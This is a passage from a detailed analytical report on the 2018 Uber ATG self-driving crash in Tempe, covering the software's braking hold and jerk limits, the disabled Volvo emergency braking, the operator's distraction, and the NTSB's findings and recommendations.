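A third option is to keep several plausible labels for an object at once, weight each by its probability, and predict a path for each. ATG's software generated several paths for an object, but it drew them from a single label at a time. With weighted labels, if the software was unsure whether Herzberg was a vehicle, a cyclist or a person on foot, its prediction would include a path across the road, weighted by the chance that she was on foot.

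The closest published work applies this idea to detections and not to labels. When Da Silva Martins and colleagues cannot tell which of several detections belongs to a pedestrian, they give each candidate a weight, with better matches weighing more and all the weights adding up to 1. They then combine the candidates into one estimated position and a measure of uncertainty. In one dimension, if candidate *k* has weight *w*ₖ, position *μ*ₖ and uncertainty *σ*ₖ, and *μ* is the weighted average position, then:

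total variance = Σ *w*ₖ*σ*ₖ² + Σ *w*ₖ(*μ*ₖ − *μ*)²

The first sum is the average uncertainty of the candidates. The second is larger when the candidates are farther apart, so serious ambiguity produces a wide estimate.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that at 3.9 seconds the software had given a 30% chance that Herzberg was walking across and a 70% chance that she would move only along her lane or not at all. By the time the car arrived, 3.7 seconds later, she would have moved either 21.3 feet to the right or not at all. The formula gives a weighted average of 6.4 feet, with a standard deviation of 9.8 feet even if each path is exact. One standard deviation above the average is 16.2 feet, and the car's lane was only 13.6 feet away, so the planner would have had a warning that the single-label predictions never gave it. The difficulty is that the average position is in the middle of the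 left lane, where neither path puts her.

When the possible labels imply very different paths, it is better to keep the paths separate and tell the planner, for example, that there is a 30% chance of someone in its lane. This would have helped in Tempe only if the classifier had given "pedestrian" a reasonable weight, and the confidence scores that could show whether it did are not public. The planner would also need a rule for how much to slow down for a 30% chance, or a 5% one. If the threshold for braking is too low, the car brakes for people who were going to wait, and if it is too high, the extra paths don't change how the car drives.

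## Why the car did not brake in the last 1.2 seconds

At 1.5 seconds before impact, with Herzberg about 28 metres ahead, the software planned to steer round her. The plan would have been reasonable for an object standing still at the edge of the lane, because it needed no hard braking. When it failed 0.3 seconds later, the car was doing 43.2 mph and only a violent manoeuvre could avoid her. ATG had a separate set of rules for that case.

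### The rules for an emergency

ATG's software treated a situation as an emergency when avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. The deceleration threshold is 0.71 g, a little over three-quarters of the hardest braking the car could manage on that road. The jerk threshold limits how quickly braking can build up. At 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s².

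The NTSB describes what the software did next, which amounts to this procedure:

1. On detecting an emergency, start action suppression, which holds back the planned braking for one second. Give the operator no alert.
2. During that second, check that the hazard is real and look for another path. The operator may take over at any point.
3. If the hazard remains after one second, work out whether braking within the two limits can still avoid the collision.
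4. If it can, brake as hard as the limits allow.
5. If it cannot, sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Do not brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact.

Step 4 is hard to reach. The procedure starts only when avoiding the collision already needs more than the limits allow. A second later the car is closer, so avoiding the collision will usually need even more. The software could therefore brake hard only if the hazard had eased during that second, for example because a car that had stopped ahead began to move again. For an obstacle that stayed in the way, the published rules lead to step 5. The NTSB's preliminary report said that emergency braking manoeuvres were "not enabled" while the computer was driving. The final report describes a more elaborate design, but for a person in the road the result would be nearly the same under either description.

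Step 5 also has the odd result that the car could brake at 7 m/s² for a collision it could avoid but would slow only gently for one it could not avoid.

### From the emergency to the impact

Action suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact. During the next second the car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph, an average deceleration of 1.2 m/s². This was the slowdown for its right turn, which the software had planned 3.6 seconds before impact.

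The label and the predicted path did not change during the hold. If the software took a reading every tenth of a second, as the timeline implies, about ten readings in a row placed a bicycle in the car's lane. The published rules do not provide for ending the hold early when the readings agree.

The hold ended 0.2 seconds before impact, with the car about 3.5 metres from Herzberg. Braking within the limits could not avoid the collision, so the software sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the ADS off. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown had started by then. It may have, since the car slowed from 40.5 to 39.0 mph in 0.18 seconds, about three times its earlier rate of deceleration. This is weak evidence because the times are rounded, and the slowdown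 would have reduced the impact speed by at most about 1 mph.

An alert at the start of the hold would probably have come too late as well. The operator needed about a second to react after looking up, so a sound at 1.2 seconds might have brought her hands to the wheel with 0.2 seconds left. To be useful, an alert had to come earlier, while the software was still unsure what it was tracking. 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a 2018 blog post on the crash, argues for this kind of warning, saying it is hard to think of a reason why a test car would not signal to its operator when it detected a probable but uncertain obstacle. A needless chime does much less harm than needless hard braking, so worry about false alarms is a poor reason to withhold a warning.

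### What braking could have achieved

The speeds in the NTSB's timeline put the car about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. It covered 18.7 metres of that during the hold. The steady deceleration needed to stop from a speed *v* within a distance *d* is *v*²/2*d*. At 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, this gives:

19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

Tempe police calculated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s², on that stretch of road. Stopping was therefore just within the car's physical ability, but it required braking harder than the 7 m/s² that ATG allowed. Rounding in the 1.2-second figure does not change this conclusion, because if the emergency began 1.15 or 1.25 seconds before impact, the distance changes by about a metre and the required deceleration stays between 8.0 and 8.8 m/s².

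Braking that cannot prevent a collision can still lower the speed of impact. If braking had started at 1.2 seconds and built up at a constant jerk *j*, then after *t* seconds the car would have travelled *vt* − *jt*³/6 and slowed from its initial speed *v* to *v* − *jt*²/2. At ATG's jerk limit of 5 m/s³, it would have covered the 22.3 metres in 1.23 seconds, lost only 3.8 metres per second and hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. Its deceleration would by then have reached 6.2 m/s², still below the permitted maximum.

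With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that ATG adopted after the crash, the deceleration reaches the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. The car then has 15.6 metres left to brake at that rate, and the impact speed is about 23 mph. The table also includes two cases with no jerk limit as outer bounds, which no real car could match.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated speed at impact |
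|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 to 18 mph |
| 9.0 m/s² at once | Stops about 1.6 metres short |

Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 35 mph carries about a fifth less energy than one at 39 mph, and one at 23 mph carries nearly two-thirds less.

These estimates are simplified and leave out any delay in the brakes. A lag of a tenth of a second would raise the two middle figures to about 36 and 26 mph. The estimates also leave out that the car was already slowing for the turn at roughly 1 m/s², which would lower the original two figures to about 31 and 22 mph. Finally, they give the car's speed at the actual point of impact, although Herzberg would have kept walking. In the 23 mph case, the car would have arrived about a quarter of a second later than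 it did. She would have walked another foot and a half by then, which probably would not have taken her and the bicycle clear of the car.

Humphreys, quoted in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*, estimated from the preliminary report that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph, which would have given Herzberg a better chance of surviving. His figure matches full braking at 6.5 m/s², the threshold in that report, for 1.3 seconds. That method ignores the extra time a braking car has to slow because it arrives later, and the time real brakes need to build up force. These effects roughly cancel, which is why his 24 mph is close to the 23 mph calculated by distance.

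The braking calculations also separate the effects of ATG's rules. If ATG had removed only the one-second hold, the software would have sounded its alert and begun the gradual slowdown a second earlier, because at 1.2 seconds the collision was already unavoidable within the limits. The NTSB does not give the rate of that slowdown, but under the jerk limit it could not have cut the impact speed below 35 mph. If ATG had kept the hold and removed only the ban on mitigation braking, hard braking would have started 3.5 metres from Herzberg, and even 7 m/s² applied instantly would have cut the impact speed only to about 37 mph. Removing both rules would have cut it to 35 mph, and reaching 23 mph would also have required a higher jerk limit. The jerk limit mattered as much as the hold, although public discussion of the crash has concentrated on the hold.

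The jerk limit also determined how early the software had to detect the danger. Stopping from about 44 mph within both of ATG's limits takes roughly 41 metres, so the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment the software still predicted that a bicycle would ride up the next lane. At 1.5 seconds, a constant deceleration of 6.8 m/s², slightly under ATG's threshold, would still have stopped the car in time, but braking that built up at 5 m/s³ would not. With the higher jerk limit, braking from 1.5 seconds would have led to an impact at about 14 mph, compared with 23 mph for braking from 1.2 seconds. The software relied on steering during those 0.3 seconds because it assumed that an "other" object stands still, and this delay also reduced how much braking could have slowed the car.

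### Needless braking and missed braking

ATG told the NTSB that it used the hold because of false alarms, in which the developmental software might detect a hazard where there was none and make the car perform an unnecessary extreme manoeuvre. The preliminary report gives Uber's stated purpose as "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

False alarms are a real problem for any car that brakes by itself, because needless hard braking can injure passengers and cause the driver behind to run into the car. The 4brad post describes how early automatic emergency braking relied on radar that also picked up bridges and overhead signs. To keep cars from braking hard under every bridge, the designers had the software ignore objects that were not moving, including stopped cars. Between September 2016 and March 2018, ATG's test vehicles were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves,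 not counting the one in Tempe. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed hard braking, so the figures do not show whether false alarms caused any of them.

A developer can make one kind of error rarer by accepting more of the other. The balance depends on how likely a hazard is to be real, how harmful each error is and whether somebody else will act if the car does not. With a human operator on board, a simple rule would be to brake when:

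*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, *q* is the probability that the operator will not act in time, *H* is the harm of hitting the person and *F* is the harm of braking hard unnecessarily. As an invented example, suppose that only one alarm in ten is real, and that hitting a pedestrian is a thousand times as harmful as an unnecessary hard stop. Braking is then the better choice if *q* is above about 1%. ATG's rules make sense if *q* is close to zero, but the case for them weakens quickly as *q* rises. The operator in Tempe was looking down, so *q* was high at the time.

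The rule leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, which was the purpose of the hold. A false hazard may disappear at the next reading, so a short wait can prevent a needless stop. Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, treat this as a general trade-off in driverless cars, whose sensors can give conflicting readings that the software needs time to reconcile. They argue that the right balance depends on the surroundings. A car that detects a possible pedestrian far ahead on an empty country road may do well to wait, but in a busy city, waiting another half-second to be sure about a jaywalker could be catastrophic.

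ATG's hold lasted one second whatever the speed or distance. At 43 mph the car travels 19 metres in a second, and in Tempe the hold used up five-sixths of the time remaining. A shorter hold would have kept some of the benefit. If the software had waited for three readings, or 0.3 seconds, and then braked with the higher jerk limit, the impact speed would have been just under 30 mph. Each extra tenth of a second of checking would have added about 2 mph to the impact speed.

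The 4brad post suggests another way to vary the response, based on the traffic behind. The car could brake readily when nobody was following, even for an obstacle it was unsure about, but would need more certainty before braking hard with another vehicle close behind. ATG's test cars had rear-facing radars, so they had at least some of the information for such a rule.

### Press accounts of pressure for a smooth ride

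The NTSB does not mention a motive for turning off the car's hard braking, but Business Insider reported one in November 2018, based on interviews with seven unnamed current and former ATG employees and on internal emails and documents. According to this account, ATG's leaders feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close the unit, and were preparing a demonstration ride for him around April 2018. In November 2017 a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking. This fits the car's behaviour in Tempe, where it planned to steer round Herzberg and then held back its brakes.

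In their email, the engineers gave safety as the reason. They argued that emergency manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, so it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". The gap in their argument is that they allowed for an operator who fails to correct the car when it brakes unnecessarily, but relied on the same operator to brake when the hazard is real.

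The emails are good evidence of what ATG decided and roughly when, if the outlet described them accurately. Their wording also resembles the NTSB's term "action suppression". The evidence on motive is weaker because it consists of the two-day interval and employees' inferences. The investigation says only that the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part" by a wish to please the boss. A shorter article on the same material, Matousek and Bort's *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, omits the "may". ATG could have had both motives, since a car that often brakes for no reason is uncomfortable and unsafe.

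Other reports support the idea that ATG counted harsh braking against its cars. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* says that Uber tracked the miles driven between "bad experiences", such as harsh braking. Engineers also told Business Insider that cars stopped for the shadows of tree branches because the software mistook them for moving objects. An Uber spokesperson denied this and said the cars stopped for actual branches in the road.

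An earlier press account probably has the mechanism wrong. In May 2018 the technology news site The Information reported, from two anonymous sources, that the software had detected Herzberg and dismissed her as a false positive. Ars Technica's *Software bug led to death in Uber's self-driving crash* (2018) repeated this, and Fox Business' *Uber self-driving car accident caused by software flaw* added that Uber's executives thought engineers had gone too far in tuning the software to react less to objects. The NTSB's timeline contains no such dismissal. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software did not react because it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. The anonymous sources may have been loosely describing the rule that ignored "other" objects outside the car's path, or the hold.

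Ars Technica is more useful on the trade-off. It cites a report that cars from Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, often swerved and hesitated, sometimes slowing for a bush beside the road. This could mean that Cruise's software was poor, or that its engineers had chosen more needless braking so that the cars would overlook fewer people.

### What the NTSB accepted and rejected

The NTSB accepted part of ATG's reasoning, writing that briefly suppressing a planned motion "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" because a system under development will raise false alarms and miss objects. But it objected to combining this hold on braking with a rule against braking when that would only soften an impact, because together they removed layers of protection from a car on a public road. Its formal finding concerns the second rule, which it concluded had increased the risk of testing.

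It seems right for a judgement on the design to emphasise the refusal to brake hard after the hold, even though in Tempe the mitigation rule would have had only 3.5 metres to work in. ATG's concern about false alarms justifies the hold much better than the refusal, because after the hold the software had spent a second checking the hazard and found it was still there. Some false alarms do last longer than a second. A shadow that the software takes for an object may still look like one after ten readings, and the car would then brake hard on a 45 mph road for no reason. But ATG accepted that risk in step 4, where it was willing to brake at up to 7 m/s², and the danger to the driver behind is the same whether or not the car can stop in time.

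The agency does not report why ATG limited jerk to 5 m/s³. Comfort is a likely reason, since passengers feel jerk as a jolt. Braking gradually also gives a driver behind more time to react. These are good reasons for a limit in ordinary driving, but they are much weaker in an emergency, when the limit prevents the car from braking even as hard as its designers allowed.

### False braking in 2025 and 2026

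Unexpected braking has remained a problem for cars in everyday use. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected deceleration. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency closed it on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard.

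The decision is some evidence that *F*, the harm of needless braking, is small when a driver is supervising, which would favour braking more readily than ATG's rules did. This evidence is weak because the complaints concerned any unexpected deceleration, not only emergency stops at 7 m/s². The demonstrated hazard was also low partly because drivers pressed the accelerator or those following left enough room.

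Regulation aims to reduce missed braking. When the NTSB published its final report in 2019, no federal standard covered automatic emergency braking. There is now a mandate, but in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA announced a move to delay the compliance deadline, which it presented as a way to ensure a safe rollout. Until the deadline, carmakers will keep more freedom to decide how readily their cars brake.

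## The missing safeguards and the NTSB's finding of cause

ATG's emergency rules left hard braking to the operator in the driver's seat. A standard XC90 has automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when the driver misses a hazard, but ATG disabled it whenever the ADS was driving. In Tempe the operator was looking down, so nothing made up for the software's mistakes.

### Why Volvo's braking was off

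The crash car had a version of City Safety, Volvo's collision-avoidance system, that could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals as well as vehicles. It warned the driver of a likely collision and then braked if the driver did not respond. The system worked normally when a person drove the car, but Volvo had enabled ATG to make it shut down when the ADS took over.

The two companies gave the NTSB the same reasons. Their radars operated on the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between a braking command from Volvo's system and one from ATG's.

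Both problems were real but solvable. ATG changed the frequency of its radars and agreed on a priority rule with Volvo before it returned to public roads nine months after the crash. It could presumably have done this earlier, with some delay to its testing.

ATG's own emergency braking also did less than Volvo's City Safety, the system it displaced, because it would not brake to soften an impact. The NTSB concluded that switching off City Safety without replacing its full capabilities had removed a layer of protection and made the testing riskier. The agency pointed out again in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) that ATG broke no rule by doing so, because there was no federal standard to meet.

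### What Volvo's braking might have done

After the crash, Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded. It used the car's known position and speed and 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, varying her speed and crossing angle based on the video from the car. In the simulation, she was on a collision path once she was fully within the radar's range and the camera's view, at 50 metres.

City Safety would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Assuming the driver did nothing, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

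These results are physically plausible. At 1.4 seconds the car was about 26 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43.6 mph. Braking at a steady 7 m/s², the limit ATG set for its own software, it would have reached that point about 0.9 seconds later than it actually did, at about 8 mph. Herzberg would have walked another 5 feet in that time, which might just have taken her clear. That would explain why small differences in her walk separated a miss from a slow impact. A tenth of a second's lag in the brakes would raise the impact speed to about 14 mph, though the car could also brake harder than 7 m/s².

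Like ATG's hold on braking, Volvo's system gave the driver about a second to act before it braked. But Volvo's system sounded a warning at the start of that period, which began 1.3 seconds earlier than ATG's hold.

The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which is generous for a camera at night. Volvo was also testing its own product and was a party to the investigation. The pedestrian function could avoid or soften collisions at up to 43 mph, and the car was slightly above that speed both when the warning would have sounded and when braking would have begun. The NTSB does not say how the system behaves just above 43 mph.

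The simulated braking was also stronger than the system's stated capability. City Safety could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and up to 30 mph for a cyclist. From 43.6 mph, the car would still have been traveling at about 14 to 16 mph on impact, but all the simulated impacts were below 10 mph. A more cautious estimate is that a standard XC90 with working sensors would have missed Herzberg or hit her at no more than about 16 mph.

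Physical tests help check the assumption about sensors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove a 2017 XC90 at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The NTSB's summary doesn't give the impact speeds or the number of runs, so it is hard to tell how often the car missed. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, found that at speeds of up to 37 mph, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid an adult crossing the road. The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. On this evidence, the standard car would probably have made the impact less severe and might have avoided it.

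Most of the benefit would have come from the braking rather than the warning. To stop in time, the operator had to be braking fully by about 1.1 seconds before impact, so a warning at 2.5 seconds would have given her 1.4 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. On the night, she took about a second from looking up to starting to steer. Earlier in the trip, she took 3 seconds to take over after an alert that the ADS was disengaging. She had less reason to hurry then because it was not an emergency, but the warning alone would have left her very little margin in the crash.

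### The operator and her supervision

ATG used to put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other, called an event tagger, followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, ATG fitted a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and it gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars. The operator in the Tempe crash had begun her training as a tagger and switched to the single-operator role on 25 October.

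By the following March she had completed the test route more than 70 times with the ADS driving. On the night of the crash the car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and the cabin camera shows her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of that time. Her longest glance, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue during the first lap, lasted 26.5 seconds, almost five times the interval between the first detection of Herzberg and the impact. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

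The streaming provider's records show that her account streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using ATG's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log shows no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash.

ATG banned operators from using hand-held phones while driving test cars, on penalty of dismissal. Investigators who visited the Tempe base saw posters next to the drivers' lounge reminding operators of the ban, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. The company did little to check that people obeyed the ban. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but managers seldom watched the recordings, usually only after somebody had reported an infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators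 breaking the phone rule. They dismissed nine and, despite the policy, retrained the other nine.

The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at ATG had watched recordings of the Tempe operator before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, the quarter when she moved to working alone.

The agency attributed her inattention to automation complacency, the loss of vigilance in people who monitor a system that rarely fails. Research on pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial operators has found that people become worse at noticing failures as they become rarer. A self-driving car's safety driver therefore becomes less reliable as the software improves. ATG relied on training and on a rule that operators keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. It could not detect in real time that an operator had stopped watching the road.

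Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, applied the same diagnosis to ATG's managers in a separate statement. He thought they dropped the second person because the tests had been going so well.

It is unclear whether a second person would have seen Herzberg, since the tagger's job was to watch a laptop, and someone doing that at night is not a dependable lookout. A colleague in the next seat would more likely have helped by deterring the operator from streaming a television show, especially as ATG encouraged its staff to report each other's infractions.

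### How long an attentive operator had

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. It counted from 5.6 seconds before impact, when the ADS detected her, and from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of the curve and she was within the area that drivers normally scan. By its figures, the operator could have stopped the car in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first moment or 1.9 seconds of the second.

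These figures match, to within rounding, the time remaining before impact minus the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. That method doesn't account for the extra time a braking car takes to arrive, so the last moment for braking comes later than the subtraction implies.

The calculation works better with distances. At 44 mph the car travelled 64.5 feet per second, and at 0.92 g it could slow by 29.6 feet per second every second. Its stopping distance was therefore:

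64.5² / (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

The car was 243 feet from the point of impact when it left the curve and about 350 feet away when the ADS first detected Herzberg. The time available before the operator had to brake was:

(243 − 70) / 64.5 ≈ 2.7 seconds, or (350 − 70) / 64.5 ≈ 4.3 seconds

The NTSB's figures are thus about 0.8 seconds too low at both points. The brakes would have needed a few tenths of a second to reach full force, which offsets part of the difference. An attentive operator probably had about 2.5 to 4 seconds.

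The human-factors specialist Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that many or most normal drivers would have hit Herzberg. He points to the low light, her dark clothes and bicycle, and her approach from the side at a place where drivers would not expect a pedestrian. He adds that long monitoring slows people's responses even when they are looking at the road, and concludes that the operator's looking away did not affect the outcome.

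The criticism of the police visibility test is persuasive. The test driver was going 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test provides little evidence of what a driver would notice at 44 mph. The argument from surprise is less persuasive, since ATG's operators had training and experience with jaywalkers.

The conclusion that looking away made no difference is too strong. An operator who braked fully, but half a second too late to stop, would still have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to below 30 mph. Green is also inconsistent about how many drivers would have failed, since he writes in his introduction only that "some normal drivers" would have. That weaker claim is easy to accept and is compatible with the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

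### Probable cause and the findings

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her. Three contributing factors were ATG's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, poor supervision of its operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which the agency attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other two were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

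The evidence for a poor safety culture is mostly organisational. ATG had a technical team for system safety but no separate division for operational safety and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager, without a background in safety.

The evidence about Herzberg is less certain than the statement implies. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that the NTSB said strongly indicates impairment. But investigators could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down. The NTSB concluded only that drugs "possibly" affected her perception and judgement. Video from the car shows her looking towards it about a second before impact.

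Arizona required almost nothing of a company that tested with a person in the car. ATG submitted no application, and the state still had not changed its requirements when the NTSB reported in November 2019. Pennsylvania, influenced by the Tempe crash, issued guidance in July 2018 that required companies testing above 25 mph to use two people or give a single operator enhanced training. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but every company testing there had obtained one. Under that guidance, ATG's Tempe operation, which used one person at up to 45 mph, would have had to provide the enhanced training.

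The NTSB did not list the ADS among the causes. In one of its 19 findings, it concluded that ATG "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of the system's limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path. The agency reasoned that the danger from a developmental system's mistakes depends on whether other safeguards catch them. This is a sensible way to judge a test programme. It also meant that the NTSB could treat the classifier's errors and the rule that discarded Herzberg's tracking history in a single finding, as limitations ATG should have managed, and had no need to work out how much each contributed.

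### The recommendations and what became of them

The NTSB made six recommendations, all to agencies and organisations. The table gives their status as of April 2026, when the NTSB last updated its page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. The closing dates come from the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

| Recipient | What the NTSB asked for | Status |
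|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require companies that test an ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Open, unacceptable response |
| NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including how companies monitor their operators | Open, unacceptable response |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention | Open, awaiting response |
| Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate applications before granting permits | Open, awaiting response |
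| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to take the same two steps | Closed December 2020, acceptable action |
| Uber ATG | Complete its safety management system | Closed April 2024 |

In its December 2019 cover letters, the NTSB (2019) asked each recipient to respond within 90 days. More than six years later, the agency still listed Arizona's two recommendations as awaiting a response. Another developer owned ATG by the time the NTSB closed its recommendation to the group.

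In its reply, NHTSA (2020) declined to make the self-assessments mandatory, arguing that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. It asked the NTSB to classify the response as acceptable, but the NTSB did not. The lack of agreed criteria is a fair reason not to grade the reports but a poor reason not to collect them. When the NTSB finished its investigation, 16 companies had submitted a self-assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

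The NTSB cannot compel anyone to act. The US Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations in writing but need not carry them out, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety* explains. Regulators must weigh the costs and benefits of a new safety rule, but the NTSB can recommend one without doing so. Jennifer Homendy, an NTSB board member, called the lack of regulation a "major failing" by the federal government and Arizona, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

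There are still no federal requirements for managing the risks of testing on public roads, according to the NTSB's 2026 page. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) reports that states continue to set their own rules with limited guidance from NHTSA.

### Other accounts of the cause

The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described the collision as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. That description is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's formal statement, which names the last link as the probable cause.

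Green's main complaint is this inconsistency. The NTSB found that people are bad at monitoring reliable automation and that ATG failed to guard against this, so he argues that it should have named ATG, not the operator, as the probable cause. He attributes the choice to a convention in transport safety that treats the event closest to the accident as the probable cause and earlier events as contributing factors. He also points out that the NTSB applied this convention inconsistently. Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure were just as close to the collision, but the agency listed her crossing as a contributing factor and left the software out.

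He suspects a wider bias towards blaming the person nearest the accident, and cites a 2009 review of 27 NTSB investigations, in 26 of which the agency named a human as the cause. He would judge causes by who had the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the death, which points to ATG and to Herzberg herself. He also faults ATG for testing with an SUV. The estimates he cites, adjusted for impact speed, put a pedestrian's risk of death 50% to 340% higher when struck by a vehicle of that class than by an ordinary car.

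Parts of Green's argument do not hold up. He quotes a passage ending in "Automation complacency!" as the NTSB's view, but it comes from Landsberg's separate statement. He also argues that the operator had good reason to expect a timely request to take over, as in a car that lets its driver do other things until it alerts them. But ATG's procedure required her to watch the road continuously and to intervene without a prompt. Complacency also explains a wandering gaze better than it explains a television show that played for the entire trip. The NTSB called her 26.5-second glance a clear example of deliberate distraction.

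His broader point still holds despite these objections. ATG caught 18 other operators using phones in under a year, although it rarely checked, so the behaviour was not unique to her. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe even with AEB off, and AEB would probably have done the same even with a distracted operator. Both safeguards failed or were missing, so calling one the cause and the other less important is a choice of emphasis. The NTSB's recommendations emphasise organisations, and none concerns the conduct of an individual operator.

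Carl Macrae's sociotechnical study of the crash, which examines how ATG's organisation and technology interacted, also looks mainly at the company. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) summarises its findings. ATG was under pressure to deliver and update a working system, and it learned slowly from its test drives because they produced more data than it could review. It put normal driving performance ahead of safety when setting limits on what the software could do, and it expected too much of people watching for hazards over long periods. Staff also felt unable to raise safety concerns, and there were fears that ATG's existence was at stake, which agrees with the press reports.

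Macrae's account explains why several safeguards were weak at the same time. Pressure to show smooth driving and put more cars on the road could largely explain the hold on braking, the missing AEB and the unwatched cabin videos, whereas the operator's phone use does not. An explanation this broad is hard to test, however, because many companies work under similar pressure without killing anyone.

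Ryan and colleagues use a more formal model, built from statements of the form "Actor(A) is Responsible for Occurrence(O)". The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI-based system, and the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. They distinguish four senses of "responsible": having a task to perform, having helped to cause an outcome, being legally liable for it and deserving moral blame for it. To analyse an accident, they chart who had which task, then mark how each task went wrong with words such as "late", "missing" and "insufficient".

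Applying the method to Tempe produces a list of eight issues from the accident findings. All but the emergency response contributed causally to the crash. Four of these seven belong to ATG: its limited monitoring of operators, its risk analysis, the disabled AEB and its safety culture. The other three are the operator's inattention, Herzberg's crossing and the lack of state and federal oversight.

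In 2019 prosecutors said that Uber ATG was not criminally liable for the crash. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. ATG settled the family's civil claim out of court, so no court decided whether any of its four failings made it liable. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test how civil liability applies to automated driving systems.

They use "liability sink" for the general danger that a human operator takes the blame for the behaviour of a system other people designed. In their account of Tempe, ATG's poor risk assessment led to software that warned the operator too late, which shifted more of the risk onto her. The term fits the legal outcome fairly well but the facts less well, because there was also a clear lapse on her part. Their model includes this lapse as insufficient monitoring, for which she is accountable.

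Ryan and colleagues seem too lenient towards ATG in one judgement. They hold the company morally responsible for its safety culture but treat its inadequate risk analysis only as a cause, because pressure to deliver may mean that this failure was not fully voluntary. Such pressure can excuse an engineer who is afraid to speak up, but it is a weaker excuse for an institution whose own leaders passed it on.

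The model also represents the ADS as a single actor that produced a late warning of the collision. It combines the classifier's wrong labels, the discarded tracking history and the one-second hold into that one event. An analyst would have to split the ADS into its parts before assigning responsibility within ATG, for example between the people who trained the perception models and the people who wrote the braking rules.

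## What the repairs and simulations show about each fault

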